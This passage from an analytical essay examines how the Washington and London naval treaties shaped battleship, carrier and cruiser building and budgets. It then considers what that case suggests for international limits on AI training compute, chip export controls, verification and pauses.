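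The holiday did, however, stop the United States from building battleships. The country completed none between *West Virginia* in 1923 and *North Carolina* in 1941. Without the holiday, the Pacific Fleet would probably have had some newer battleships at Pearl Harbor, if Congress had been willing to buy them. It is doubtful that they would have deterred Japan. The old ones did not, and Japan attacked with carriers, including its two newest, *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*, which it had begun building within eighteen months of the end of the limits.

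## Would carriers and cruisers have come without the treaties?

Navies would almost certainly have built new cruisers in the 1920s without the treaties, though probably fewer of 10,000 tons. It is less certain that the United States would have built large carriers. The treaties redirected effort only if governments would have built the banned battleships, the treaties stopped them, and the money went into other weapons that worked. Historians can partly test these conditions against naval budgets, shipbuilding records and the battles of 1942.

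### How many of the battleships would governments have finished?

In November 1921 the United States was building fifteen capital ships, of which only three were well advanced. The other twelve, six *South Dakota*-class battleships and six *Lexington*-class battlecruisers, were about 4 to 39 per cent complete.

Congress was responsible for much of the delay. It had approved the programme in 1916 by 71 votes to 8 in the Senate and 283 to 51 in the House, but it had to vote the money each year. After the war it voted less, and the General Board complained in 1919 and 1920 that the programme was falling behind. Andrade thinks the United States would probably never have completed it. War-weariness was only part of the reason, since House Democrats had already gone on record against new battleships in 1912, according to *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives*.

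But a failed conference might have changed Congress's mind. President Harding planned to talk sweetly to the other powers first and, if they refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" The U.S. Naval Institute adds that he wanted an offer drastic enough to secure Congress's support if the Europeans turned it down. Something similar happened after the Geneva conference of 1927 collapsed. Eighteen months later, Congress authorised fifteen cruisers and a carrier.

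Britain ordered four battlecruisers in the autumn of 1921, at about £8 million each, and suspended the contracts within a week of Hughes's speech. Lloyd George wanted to cut naval spending, but The National Interest reports that he also said he "would pawn his shirt rather than allow America to dominate the seas". Without the treaties, Britain would probably have built these four ships and argued over whether to build more.

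Japan's position was the most strained. Its 1920 plan covered four battleships, four battlecruisers, twelve cruisers and many smaller ships for 680 million yen (Marlborough Express, *Japanese Navy*, 1920). The March 1921 budget gave half the national revenue to armaments (Auckland Star, *Japan's Big Fleet*, 1921). Katō Tomosaburō privately admitted that Japan had no chance of building its eight-eight fleet, and days before the conference he told reporters that he was ready to cut the programme. He added that Japan had never expected a navy equal to Britain's or America's (Papers Past, *Will Cut Down*).

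Japanese shipyards nevertheless kept working while the delegates talked. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022) records that they launched *Kaga* that November and laid the keel of another battlecruiser. Japan had already paid for much of the work on the ships it had begun, so it would probably have finished them and postponed or dropped the rest.

The treaty therefore stopped some battleships that navies would have completed and others that governments were likely to abandon. It is hard to say who would have won an open race, because the United States had the money for all of its ships but lacked the political will to build them, while Japan was willing to build but lacked the money. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* predicts that Japan would have gone broke first, and would then have had to give up its place as a first-class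 naval power or go to war. Andrade thinks Japan would probably have ended up with well over three-fifths of American battleship strength. The outcome depends on how long Congress would have let Japan catch up before voting more money.

### Where the money went

| Financial year | United States ($ million) | Britain (£ million) | Japan (million yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 816 | 82 | 480 |
| 1923 | 387 | 58 | 280 |
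| 1925 | 346 | 60 | 230 |
| 1930 | 370 | 52 | 240 |
| 1936 | 529 | 81 | 570 |

The American figures up to 1930 are the sums Congress appropriated, according to Andrade. The 1936 figure is the amount spent, and the British and Japanese figures are approximate.

All three navies had much less money in 1925 than in 1921, but the treaty was not the only reason. Months before the conference met, Congress passed a budget that cut American naval funding from $816 million to $540 million for the financial year 1922. That cut made up 59 per cent of the total fall between 1921 and 1925, and it came mostly from winding down the wartime navy.

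The remaining fall, of about $195 million a year, is a fairer measure of what the treaty could have freed. Some of it did go into carriers and cruisers. The navy expected to spend $22.4 million on finishing each of *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Andrade puts the new cruisers at a little over $10 million each. If we spread the two carriers and the eight cruisers of the 1924 programme over five years, they cost about

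(2 × 22.4 + 8 × 10) / 5 ≈ $25 million a year,

or 13 per cent of the fall. Even if the real costs were double, three-quarters of the money left the navy. Aircraft did not absorb it either. The Bureau of Aeronautics received only about $15 million a year until 1926, when Congress approved a five-year plan for 1,000 naval aircraft after a long public quarrel over air power.

Britain offers better evidence that the treaties redirected spending. Cancelling four battlecruisers saved about £32 million, and the two battleships that the treaty let Britain build instead cost about £15 million, for a net saving of £17 million. The British Empire then spent about £26 million on thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers. Money for new ships moved from battlecruisers to cruisers, even though the total naval budget shrank by about a quarter. But even without a treaty, the Admiralty would have needed to replace its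 worn-out wartime cruisers, and it might have found some of the £26 million to do so.

Japan's naval spending fell by half, although Katō had said in March 1922, by wireless from the ship taking him home, that the world was wrong to think the agreed reductions meant a great financial saving (Papers Past, *The Naval Holiday*). When he became prime minister that June, he also made the army accept a cut of 40 million yen (Papers Past, *Japan's New Cabinet*), so he was not saving on battleships to spend more on soldiers.

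The navy still took about 15 per cent of Japan's national spending in 1924–25, about twice the British share of 7 per cent that the First Lord of the Admiralty gave in Hansard (1925). Naval funding recovered only as the treaties were ending. In November 1935 the navy won £40 million of a £158.7 million budget, or 25 per cent, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Japanese Budget* (1935). The following April the navy minister asked for £8 million more, citing the end of the Washington treaty, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1936).

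The number of ships under construction provides a check on these budgets. If the treaty had pushed a great deal of effort into smaller warships, shipyards should have been building more of them in 1925 than in 1921. Andrade's figures show that the three main navies together had fewer under construction in 1925.

| Ships under construction | United States, 1921 → 1925 | Britain, 1921 → 1925 | Japan, 1921 → 1925 |
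|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0 → 2 | 1 → 3 | 0 → 2 |
| Cruisers | 8 → 2 | 6 → 10 | 6 → 10 |
| Destroyers | 0 → 0 | 8 → 3 | 32 → 22 |
| Submarines | 38 → 9 | 6 → 3 | 19 → 24 |
| **Total** | 46 → 13 | 21 → 19 | 57 → 58 |

The total fell from 124 ships to 90. The 1921 figures include ships left over from wartime programmes, and the ships of 1925 were larger on average, so effort fell by less than the number of ships. But Japan was building almost exactly as many small warships before the treaty as after it. Andrade notes that Japan had authorised its programme of smaller ships in 1920, largely suspended it during the conference and resumed it in 1922. Japan meant those cruisers and submarines to serve alongside the battleships that the treaty then banned. The treaty may have changed their size and purpose, but Japan had already decided to build them.

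The London treaty provides a second test because it saved the United States the cost of replacing battleships from 1931 and left plenty of room for other ships. In May 1930, Representative Fred Britten introduced a bill to fill that room with carriers, light cruisers, destroyers and submarines, at a cost of more than $500 million. Andrade records that Congress took no action on it. In September 1931, six days before the Japanese army attacked in Manchuria, House Appropriations Committee chairman Will Wood told reporters that "no wars are in sight" and that the navy therefore did not need to reach treaty strength.

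Negotiations could even reduce spending on the ships the treaties permitted. Hall finds that Britain cut its cruiser programmes in 1927 and 1929 because it hoped other countries would do the same at the coming conferences. The Treasury also used each conference to argue against spending, since there was little point in building up to a limit that might soon be lower.

The United States and Japan, at least, therefore saved most of the money that the treaties freed. The treaties had a larger effect on what navies bought with the rest, especially on *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and on the size of the new cruisers.

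### What navies ordered when the holiday ended

If fifteen years of limits had led admirals to prefer carriers, their orders should reflect that preference after the limits ended. The table counts the ships that the five treaty powers laid down between January 1937 and December 1940, excluding small carriers and conversions.

| Navy | Battleships | Fleet carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 1 |
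| Britain | 7 | 6 |
| Japan | 4 | 2 |
| Italy | 2 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **22** | **10** |

France and Italy had also begun six battleships between 1932 and 1936, under exceptions the treaties allowed them. The New York Navy Yard, which had spent the early 1930s on cruisers and smaller ships, had orders for five battleships by 1941, according to Columbia University's *Naval Ship Production, 1929-1941*.

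The US Navy had done the most to develop large air groups, yet in four years it laid down eight battleships and only one carrier. Britain, whose air groups were small, began six carriers. Even the huge American building law of July 1940 provided more tonnage for battleships (385,000 tons) than for carriers (200,000 tons).

Some of these battleship orders were overdue replacements, because the building holiday had left navies with old ships. The newest American battleship dated from 1923 and the oldest from 1912. The number of orders therefore overstates how much navies preferred battleships. But a navy that believed carriers had made battleships obsolete would have retired its old ones without replacing them, and no major navy did that.

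Some officers had changed their minds long before. MacDonald quotes Admiral William Sims, who argued in October 1925 that a small, fast carrier could destroy a battleship and that the fast carrier was "the capital ship of the future". By then Sims had retired, and the officers who chose the navy's ships did not share his view. They wanted carriers to work with battleships by scouting, attacking enemy carriers and protecting the battle line from aircraft.

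War quickly changed these priorities. After losing four carriers at Midway, Japan converted the unfinished third ship of the *Yamato* class into a carrier. In 1943 the United States cancelled five battleships that would have been bigger than its *Iowa* class. The treaties had given navies some carriers to experiment with, but navies stopped building battleships because of what they saw in combat.

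Hall goes further and calls the battleship effectively obsolete between the wars, because it needed so many aircraft and escorts to protect it. On this view, the building holiday helped the Western navies. Gunnery battles between battleships were rare, as he says, but they did happen. In November 1942 the new American battleship *Washington* wrecked the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* off Guadalcanal, on a night when no carrier could have done so.

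### The treaty fleet in battle

*The Effectiveness of the "Washington Treaty" Navy* (Hone, 1979) describes the Washington treaty as an attempt to leave each navy the minimum it needed for an effective defence, while making victory in an offensive war too uncertain for anyone to risk one. This is a useful standard for judging the American fleet, and the Second World War tested how well the US Navy had planned within those limits.

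The treaty system failed to deter Japan, which gambled on war in 1941, almost five years after the limits had lapsed. The fleet did much better as a defensive force. Carriers fought each other in four Pacific battles in 1942, and these ships can be divided by whether their navies had begun them as carriers, or converted them to carriers, before the end of 1936.

| Battle in 1942 | American carriers engaged | From the treaty years | Japanese carriers engaged | From the treaty years |
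|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Sea, May | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Midway, June | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Solomons, August | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Santa Cruz, October | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Total appearances** | **9** | **7** | **14** | **5** |

Carriers from the treaty years accounted for 78 per cent of the American appearances but only 36 per cent of the Japanese ones. *Hornet* was the only newer American carrier, while Japan relied heavily on the newer *Shōkaku* and *Zuikaku*. Two of the smaller Japanese carriers had started as tenders during the treaty years, and counting them would raise the Japanese share to half.

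Aircraft from *Lexington*, *Saratoga*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* sank all six Japanese carriers lost in 1942. This is strong evidence that the US Navy had used its treaty allowance well, but weak evidence that the treaty caused the victories. If the United States had built more carriers without a treaty, those would have fought instead.

The cruisers fought in most of the surface battles around Guadalcanal, often at night in confined waters, where their long-range guns were little help. Five of the eighteen American heavy cruisers built within the London allowance sank in 1942.

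The treaty fleet mattered mainly because it held out until newer ships arrived. In June 1944, the Americans killed most of Japan's remaining carrier pilots in the Battle of the Philippine Sea. Of the fifteen carriers in the main American force, only *Enterprise* dated from the years of the treaty limits.

### If *Lexington* had been a battlecruiser

Van Tol expects that without the treaty, Congress would have paid to finish *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as battlecruisers instead of carriers. If it had, and had remained as careful with money as it was in the 1920s, how many carriers would the US Navy have had at the end of 1930?

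The US Navy would still have had *Langley*. Any other carrier would have had to be a new ship. *Ranger* entered service five years and four months after Congress authorised her. At that pace, a carrier ready by the end of 1930 would have needed approval by about August 1925.

Congress passed only one law for major new warships in that period, the act of December 1924 that authorised eight cruisers. The question is whether that act would also have included a carrier without the treaties. The navy would certainly have wanted one. The General Board had repeated its request for carriers in February 1921, and with only *Langley* in service its case would have been stronger than it was in 1924, when *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were already under construction.

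But the House had passed the cruiser bill by only 168 votes to 138. The navy estimated that a large carrier would cost $27.1 million, which would have added about a third to the cost of the eight cruisers. Congress would also have been paying for the battlecruisers. A single carrier seems possible, perhaps a small one like the British *Hermes*, but two large ones seem very unlikely.

| Case at the end of 1930 | American carriers | Aircraft (approximate) |
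|---|---|---|
| What happened | *Langley*, *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | 180 |
| No treaty, no new carrier | *Langley* | 28 |
| No treaty, one small carrier | *Langley* and a ship like *Hermes* | 50 to 70 |
| No treaty, one large carrier | *Langley* and a ship the size of *Lexington* | 105 |

The small carrier's aircraft count is a range because American crews might have parked more aircraft on her deck than the 20 or so that *Hermes* carried. In each case without the treaty, the navy would have had about 15 to 60 per cent of the carrier aircraft it actually had.

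Much of American carrier development would have happened anyway, because neither the war games at Newport nor Reeves's work on *Langley* depended on the treaty. But the navy would have lacked practice with large numbers of aircraft, and the General Board would have had no trials of a big, fast carrier to study when it designed *Yorktown*. The navy would probably have got its first large carrier between 1930 and 1934 instead of in 1927. It might have made up the delay by 1941, but it would have had less time to learn from mistakes.

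A bigger battle fleet would also have competed with aviation for sailors. Enlisted strength fell from 119,205 in 1921 to 85,321 in 1929. If the navy had finished the twelve capital ships that were furthest from completion, with crews of about 1,300 each, it would have needed 15,600 men, or 18 per cent of the 1929 total. It could have found some of them by retiring older battleships, but it would have been tempted to leave other ships, including carriers, short of crew to find the rest.

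Harris (2025), in *U.S. Navy and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, guesses instead that without the treaty American carriers would have become hybrids, closer to gun-armed warships that also flew aircraft. This seems doubtful, because the carriers that the navy's designers drew in 1920 and 1921 had heavier guns than later ones but still relied mainly on their aircraft.

The weakest assumption in this counterfactual is the first, that Congress would have finished all six battlecruisers without a treaty. If Congress no longer wanted to complete the half-built hulls, it might have agreed to the navy's existing plans to convert one or two of them into carriers. The treaty made the conversion of *Lexington* and *Saratoga* much more likely by ruling out finishing them as battlecruisers, but the conversion could have happened without it.

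Without the treaty, Japan would probably have completed *Akagi* as a battlecruiser and *Kaga* as a battleship. In 1930 it might have had only *Hōshō* and perhaps a small sister ship, planned before the conference, as carriers. Britain would still have had *Eagle*, *Hermes* and *Furious*, so its early lead in carriers would have lasted longer.

The question requires much less speculation for cruisers, because all three main navies were already building them before the conference. Without the 10,000-ton limit, navies would probably have increased the size of their cruisers more gradually, and some would eventually have gone past 10,000 tons. There would also have been more battlecruisers to hunt them, which would have made a large, thinly armoured cruiser a worse investment.

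### What historians have concluded

Kuehn argues that the treaty limits spurred the US Navy to innovate, and he blames Morison for the "myth" that the Washington treaty had a uniformly bad effect on naval innovation and design. Pearlman thinks Kuehn proves his case "hands down". That is too generous because, although Kuehn shows that the General Board planned intelligently within the limits, its small budgets would have forced it to be inventive with or without a treaty.

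Morison's complaint is partly about having too few ships and bases to defend the Philippines, a problem that even a navy with good ideas can have. He was right that the American position in 1941 was weak, but Congress was responsible for much of that weakness.

Hall concludes that the treaty system broke down because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive", leaving important navies and classes of ship outside its limits. He is less interested in whether the treaties made any one navy more inventive, but he argues that the system slowed the development of ships. By his account, a capital ship, cruiser or submarine launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier, which he thinks was true of no other peacetime period of that length in the previous century.

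Hall and Kuehn reach seemingly opposite conclusions because they are measuring different things. Hall writes about hulls, guns and engines, while Kuehn writes about how the navy meant to fight. A navy could well improve its methods while its ships changed slowly. Hall also says that the most important naval advances of the period were in aviation, radar and hunting submarines, which he leaves outside his study. He suggests that navies may have given more attention to radar and sonar because they could not compete in the size of their ships.

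In Hall's view, the treaties' greatest success was political, because they let Britain give up its naval supremacy to the United States gradually and without a quarrel. An open building race would have produced the same result at much greater cost to Britain, and might have lost it American goodwill.

The political scientist Emily Goldman, in *Sunken Treaties* (1994), credits the Washington settlement with more than Hall does. She argues that it worked because it combined naval limits with agreements about China and the Pacific, and that later conferences failed because they bargained over ships without addressing the political disputes. Kaufman, in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990), is more critical, and thinks American leaders expected too much from limits on a rival as ambitious as Japan and neglected their own navy.

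Andrade's evidence supports Kaufman's claim of neglect but makes it less clear that the treaties were to blame. He finds that naval limits succeeded when the powers had few serious disputes and failed when they had many, which suggests that no naval treaty could have restrained Japan after 1931. He also judges that the treaties generally made the United States safer, because they held Japan to a ratio that Congress would not have paid to maintain.

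## What the naval case suggests about limits on AI

People who write about artificial intelligence have used the naval treaties both as a precedent for limiting it and as a warning against trying. Many of the limits they discuss would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as the treaties capped tonnage. The naval case can suggest which details of such a cap to examine, but a single case cannot predict how the cap would work, especially one in which Congress's budgets mattered as much as the treaty's terms.

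### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not agreed to limit its development. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

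Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both wanted a human involved in launching any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it resembles the London treaty's rules on submarine attacks against merchant ships more than its tonnage limits.

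On 29 September, six American companies, all among the largest AI developers, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

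Some people inside the industry want more than this. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and a broader pacing of the frontier.

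The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that a runaway in self-improvement might take six more generations of models. With one wait per generation, the total delay would be:

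- at 14 days: 6 × 14 = 84 days
- at 60 to 90 days: 360 to 540 days

The naval building holiday lasted fifteen years. Even the shorter wait would have some effect on how a company uses its newest model, but Congress has not enacted the longer one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the plan outside Anthropic.

### The case against signing anything

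The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* uses the Washington treaty to argue that the United States should talk with China but sign no limits. It says that by the time Japan left, the other navies had spent years planning around limits their rival no longer accepted, so the treaty favoured the party willing to abandon it. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale. Outsiders could not tell an AI research programme that complied with a treaty from one that violated it, so an honest country could fall behind without knowing it.

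The convention is a better example than the naval treaties. Japan left the treaties openly and gained no head start in battleships, and Congress had done more than the treaties to keep the American fleet small. The 14-inch guns of *King George V* are stronger evidence for R Street's case, because Britain had chosen them to suit a limit that Japan then refused.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a 2026 paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg think that counting and capping cannot work for AI. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They expect China to cheat, as Germany did under the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union did in the Cold War. They would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud access.

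Enforcing those controls requires some of the same knowledge as enforcing a treaty, since officials have to find out where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg describe how hard that already is. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Still, a government can block a sale without knowing what the buyer would have trained, while treaty inspectors would have to establish how many chips a country has and what it does with them.

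The naval treaties are also a less discouraging precedent than the two Dodge and Hochberg chose. Japan and Italy cheated, but their hidden tonnage changed the naval balance much less than America's failure to build up to its treaty limits did.

### The case for a treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that advances towards AI far more capable than people. The best argument for such a treaty is that a country that secretly built an AI it could not control might be among the victims, whereas a navy that secretly built a battleship became stronger. This gives each side a reason to comply only if its leaders believe in the danger.

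In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country would not be enough. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, doubts that the two countries can reach a deal while one is ahead. He writes that states of unequal strength have never regulated a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the follower. The Washington treaty comes close to a counterexample, because the United States gave up most of the capital ships it was building and Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of American strength.

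Katō Tomosaburō accepted that ratio because he thought Japan would lose an open race, and Mahmood allows that a state may settle for less when it cannot win. Mahmood also reports that some American policymakers want to extend the US lead in AI from six to twelve months to as much as two years before negotiating. The naval case gives them some support, since the United States had fifteen unfinished capital ships when Hughes bargained. Lifland would instead have the United States stop first. The naval case gives that position some support too, because Hughes opened by offering to scrap more tonnage than he asked of anyone else, but he made his offer conditional on the others agreeing.

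### From tons to training runs

The naval terms have rough counterparts in AI.

| Notion | At sea | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Redirection | Effort moves from battleships to land-based bombers | Effort moves from larger training runs to better algorithms |
| Conversion | Battlecruiser hulls become carriers | Chips bought for training run finished models |
| Allowance | 135,000 tons of carriers | A national quota of compute |
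| Ceiling | 10,000-ton cruisers | Chips or models just below a threshold |
| Exemption | Carriers under 10,000 tons | Small, specialised models |
| Cheating | *Gorizia*'s undeclared weight | An undeclared data centre |
| Breakout | Tenders designed to become carriers | Chips, code and data ready for a banned training run |

A ton of displacement did not measure fighting power, and training compute does not measure what a model can do. R Street says that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, but compute comes fairly close. For a language model, a common estimate is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or part of one) in the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

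6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

An inspector could compare such a figure with the number of chips and how long they ran. The parties would first have to agree on what to count, as the naval powers did with standard displacement. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, but that figure left out earlier experiments, much as standard displacement left out fuel. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to count failed runs, later rounds of training, and the compute that other models used to generate training text.

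Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on warships. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how American inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz favour arms control for military AI, but point out that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

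### Chips designed to the export limit

AI's nearest equivalent of the treaty cruiser is a computer chip. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The score is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

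Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes a second with other chips. The department had set its limits just low enough to cover an existing product. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a slower link, and later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100.

| Chip | Processing score | Link (gigabytes a second) | Designed for which rule? |
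|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | None |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | None |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 2022 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2023 |

In October 2023 the department dropped the link test and added a lower processing threshold of 2,400 for many chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which came within 2 per cent of that threshold. The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's processing score but had faster memory, which helps more with running a finished model than with training one. Like the designers of treaty cruisers, Nvidia's designers built up to the limit and concentrated on improving what the rule did not restrict.

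The government required licences for the H20 too in April 2025, then loosened its policy. By November 2026 the more powerful H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, though Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few because they were trying to develop their own. That month the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, where they had been able to rent chips they could not import.

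The effect on Chinese research is harder to establish. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, explains that they avoided a common way of splitting calculations between chips because the H800's slower link made it inefficient. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for the company than money. This is good evidence that the rule shaped some of its engineering. But cheaper training is useful with or without an embargo, and some of V3's other savings, such as calculating with shorter numbers, would have helped on any chip.

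Export controls also differ from a treaty because one side imposes them on the other. Chinese developers never promised to respect them, so they had less reason than a treaty member to avoid smuggling or remote access.

### What a cap on training would leave free

A cap on each training run would be a qualitative limit, like the 10,000-ton limit on each cruiser. Developers could train as many models below the cap as they could afford and look for other ways to improve them.

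**Algorithms.** Better methods let a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual improvements in small models and added others from published research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Much of the rest appeared only as models grew. Over five years, these two rates imply very different gains:

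- at the earlier estimate: 22,000^(5/11) ≈ 94 times
- at the most that small models showed: 100^(5/11) ≈ 8 times

If progress under a cap followed the higher figure, the cap would soon mean little unless governments kept lowering it. The lower figure would give them much more time. Both are fast compared with the progress in American cruisers, whose designers took five years to roughly double the protection they got from the same tonnage.

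**Inference** is the computing a finished model does when someone uses it. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues briefly trained an existing model on 1,000 examples, then made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. Its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 50 to 57 per cent. The gain needed no larger training run, though the original model had needed a very large one.

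Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that a mid-sized model trained this way solved 72.6 per cent of a set of mathematics problems, while a model of the same size trained by trial and error solved 47 per cent. Dodge and Hochberg think that DeepSeek's own models almost certainly learned from Western ones. If everyone obeyed a cap, distillation would help weaker developers catch up but would do less to raise the maximum capability, because nobody would have a model above the cap to copy.

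The Arc Institute's Evo 2, released in February 2025, was trained on DNA instead of text, using about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a fifth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A cap on training compute at that level would not restrict a specialised model like this, although a model that can design genetic sequences might be more dangerous in biology than a much larger chatbot.

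A treaty could close some of these routes by limiting a country's total compute as well as the compute used in each training run. Research also uses compute, which would matter more if AI did most of the research. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's view that the progress of fully self-improving models would depend almost entirely on available compute. In that case, a limit on total compute would slow both algorithmic progress and training, but it would also restrict ordinary commercial uses of AI.

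### Would a pause store up a surge?

Writers on online forums have asked whether progress would build up during a pause in AI development and arrive all at once when the pause ended. Some cite the enormous American fleet of 1945, which followed years of treaty limits, but the war explains it better, since Congress approved its largest building programme only after France fell in 1940. The building holiday had even reduced Britain's capacity for a surge by weakening its arms firms.

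AI could be different if a cap applied only to training. Companies would still buy chips to serve customers, and researchers would still improve algorithms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock of chips and the efficiency of algorithms each double every year during a three-year pause. When it ended, a developer could at once attempt a run with

2³ × 2³ = 64 times

the effective compute of its last one. Without the pause it would have reached that scale anyway, but through several intermediate models whose faults it could have studied. If the treaty had also frozen the stock of chips, the jump would be 8 times.

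A treaty could reduce the jump by raising the cap in stages. The two large American carriers of 1927 show why this would help, since the navy used what it learned from them to correct *Ranger*'s faults in later ships.

### Files, firms and freed money

A battleship took years to build in plain view. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights. If the file holds a trillion numbers at one byte each, copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes

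(8 × 10¹²) / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. Japan needed about a year to turn the tender *Takasaki* into a carrier. Scrapping a ship was also final in a way that deleting a model is not, because another copy may exist.

Large data centres are much easier to find than files, so inspectors could count them somewhat as naval attachés counted keels. Finding out what the chips inside were calculating would be harder, more like finding out *Gorizia*'s true weight, which required a dry dock.

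AI also differs from navies in who builds it. Fujimoto and Benz note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Governments also ran the navies, which had to ask legislatures for money each year. Congress kept most of what the naval limits saved, which left little to redirect. AI companies raise money from investors and customers, and Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day of the September accord, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that already owned the chips would have good reason to use them for whatever a cap still allowed. Redirection could therefore be stronger in AI than it was in the navies, unless investors lost interest in companies that could not train larger models.

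Whether that would be good depends on where the effort went. Noahpinion suggests that slower progress might allow, among other things, better security around biological laboratories and better alignment, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend. Developers might also put the effort into specialised systems that are harder to monitor, as Japan put some of its effort into torpedoes and bombers.

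The Washington treaty steered naval innovation in one respect, by letting navies add weight to old battleships only for certain kinds of protection. An AI limit could similarly exempt work on safeguards. But research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, so developers would be tempted to stretch the exemption, as the US Navy did for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.
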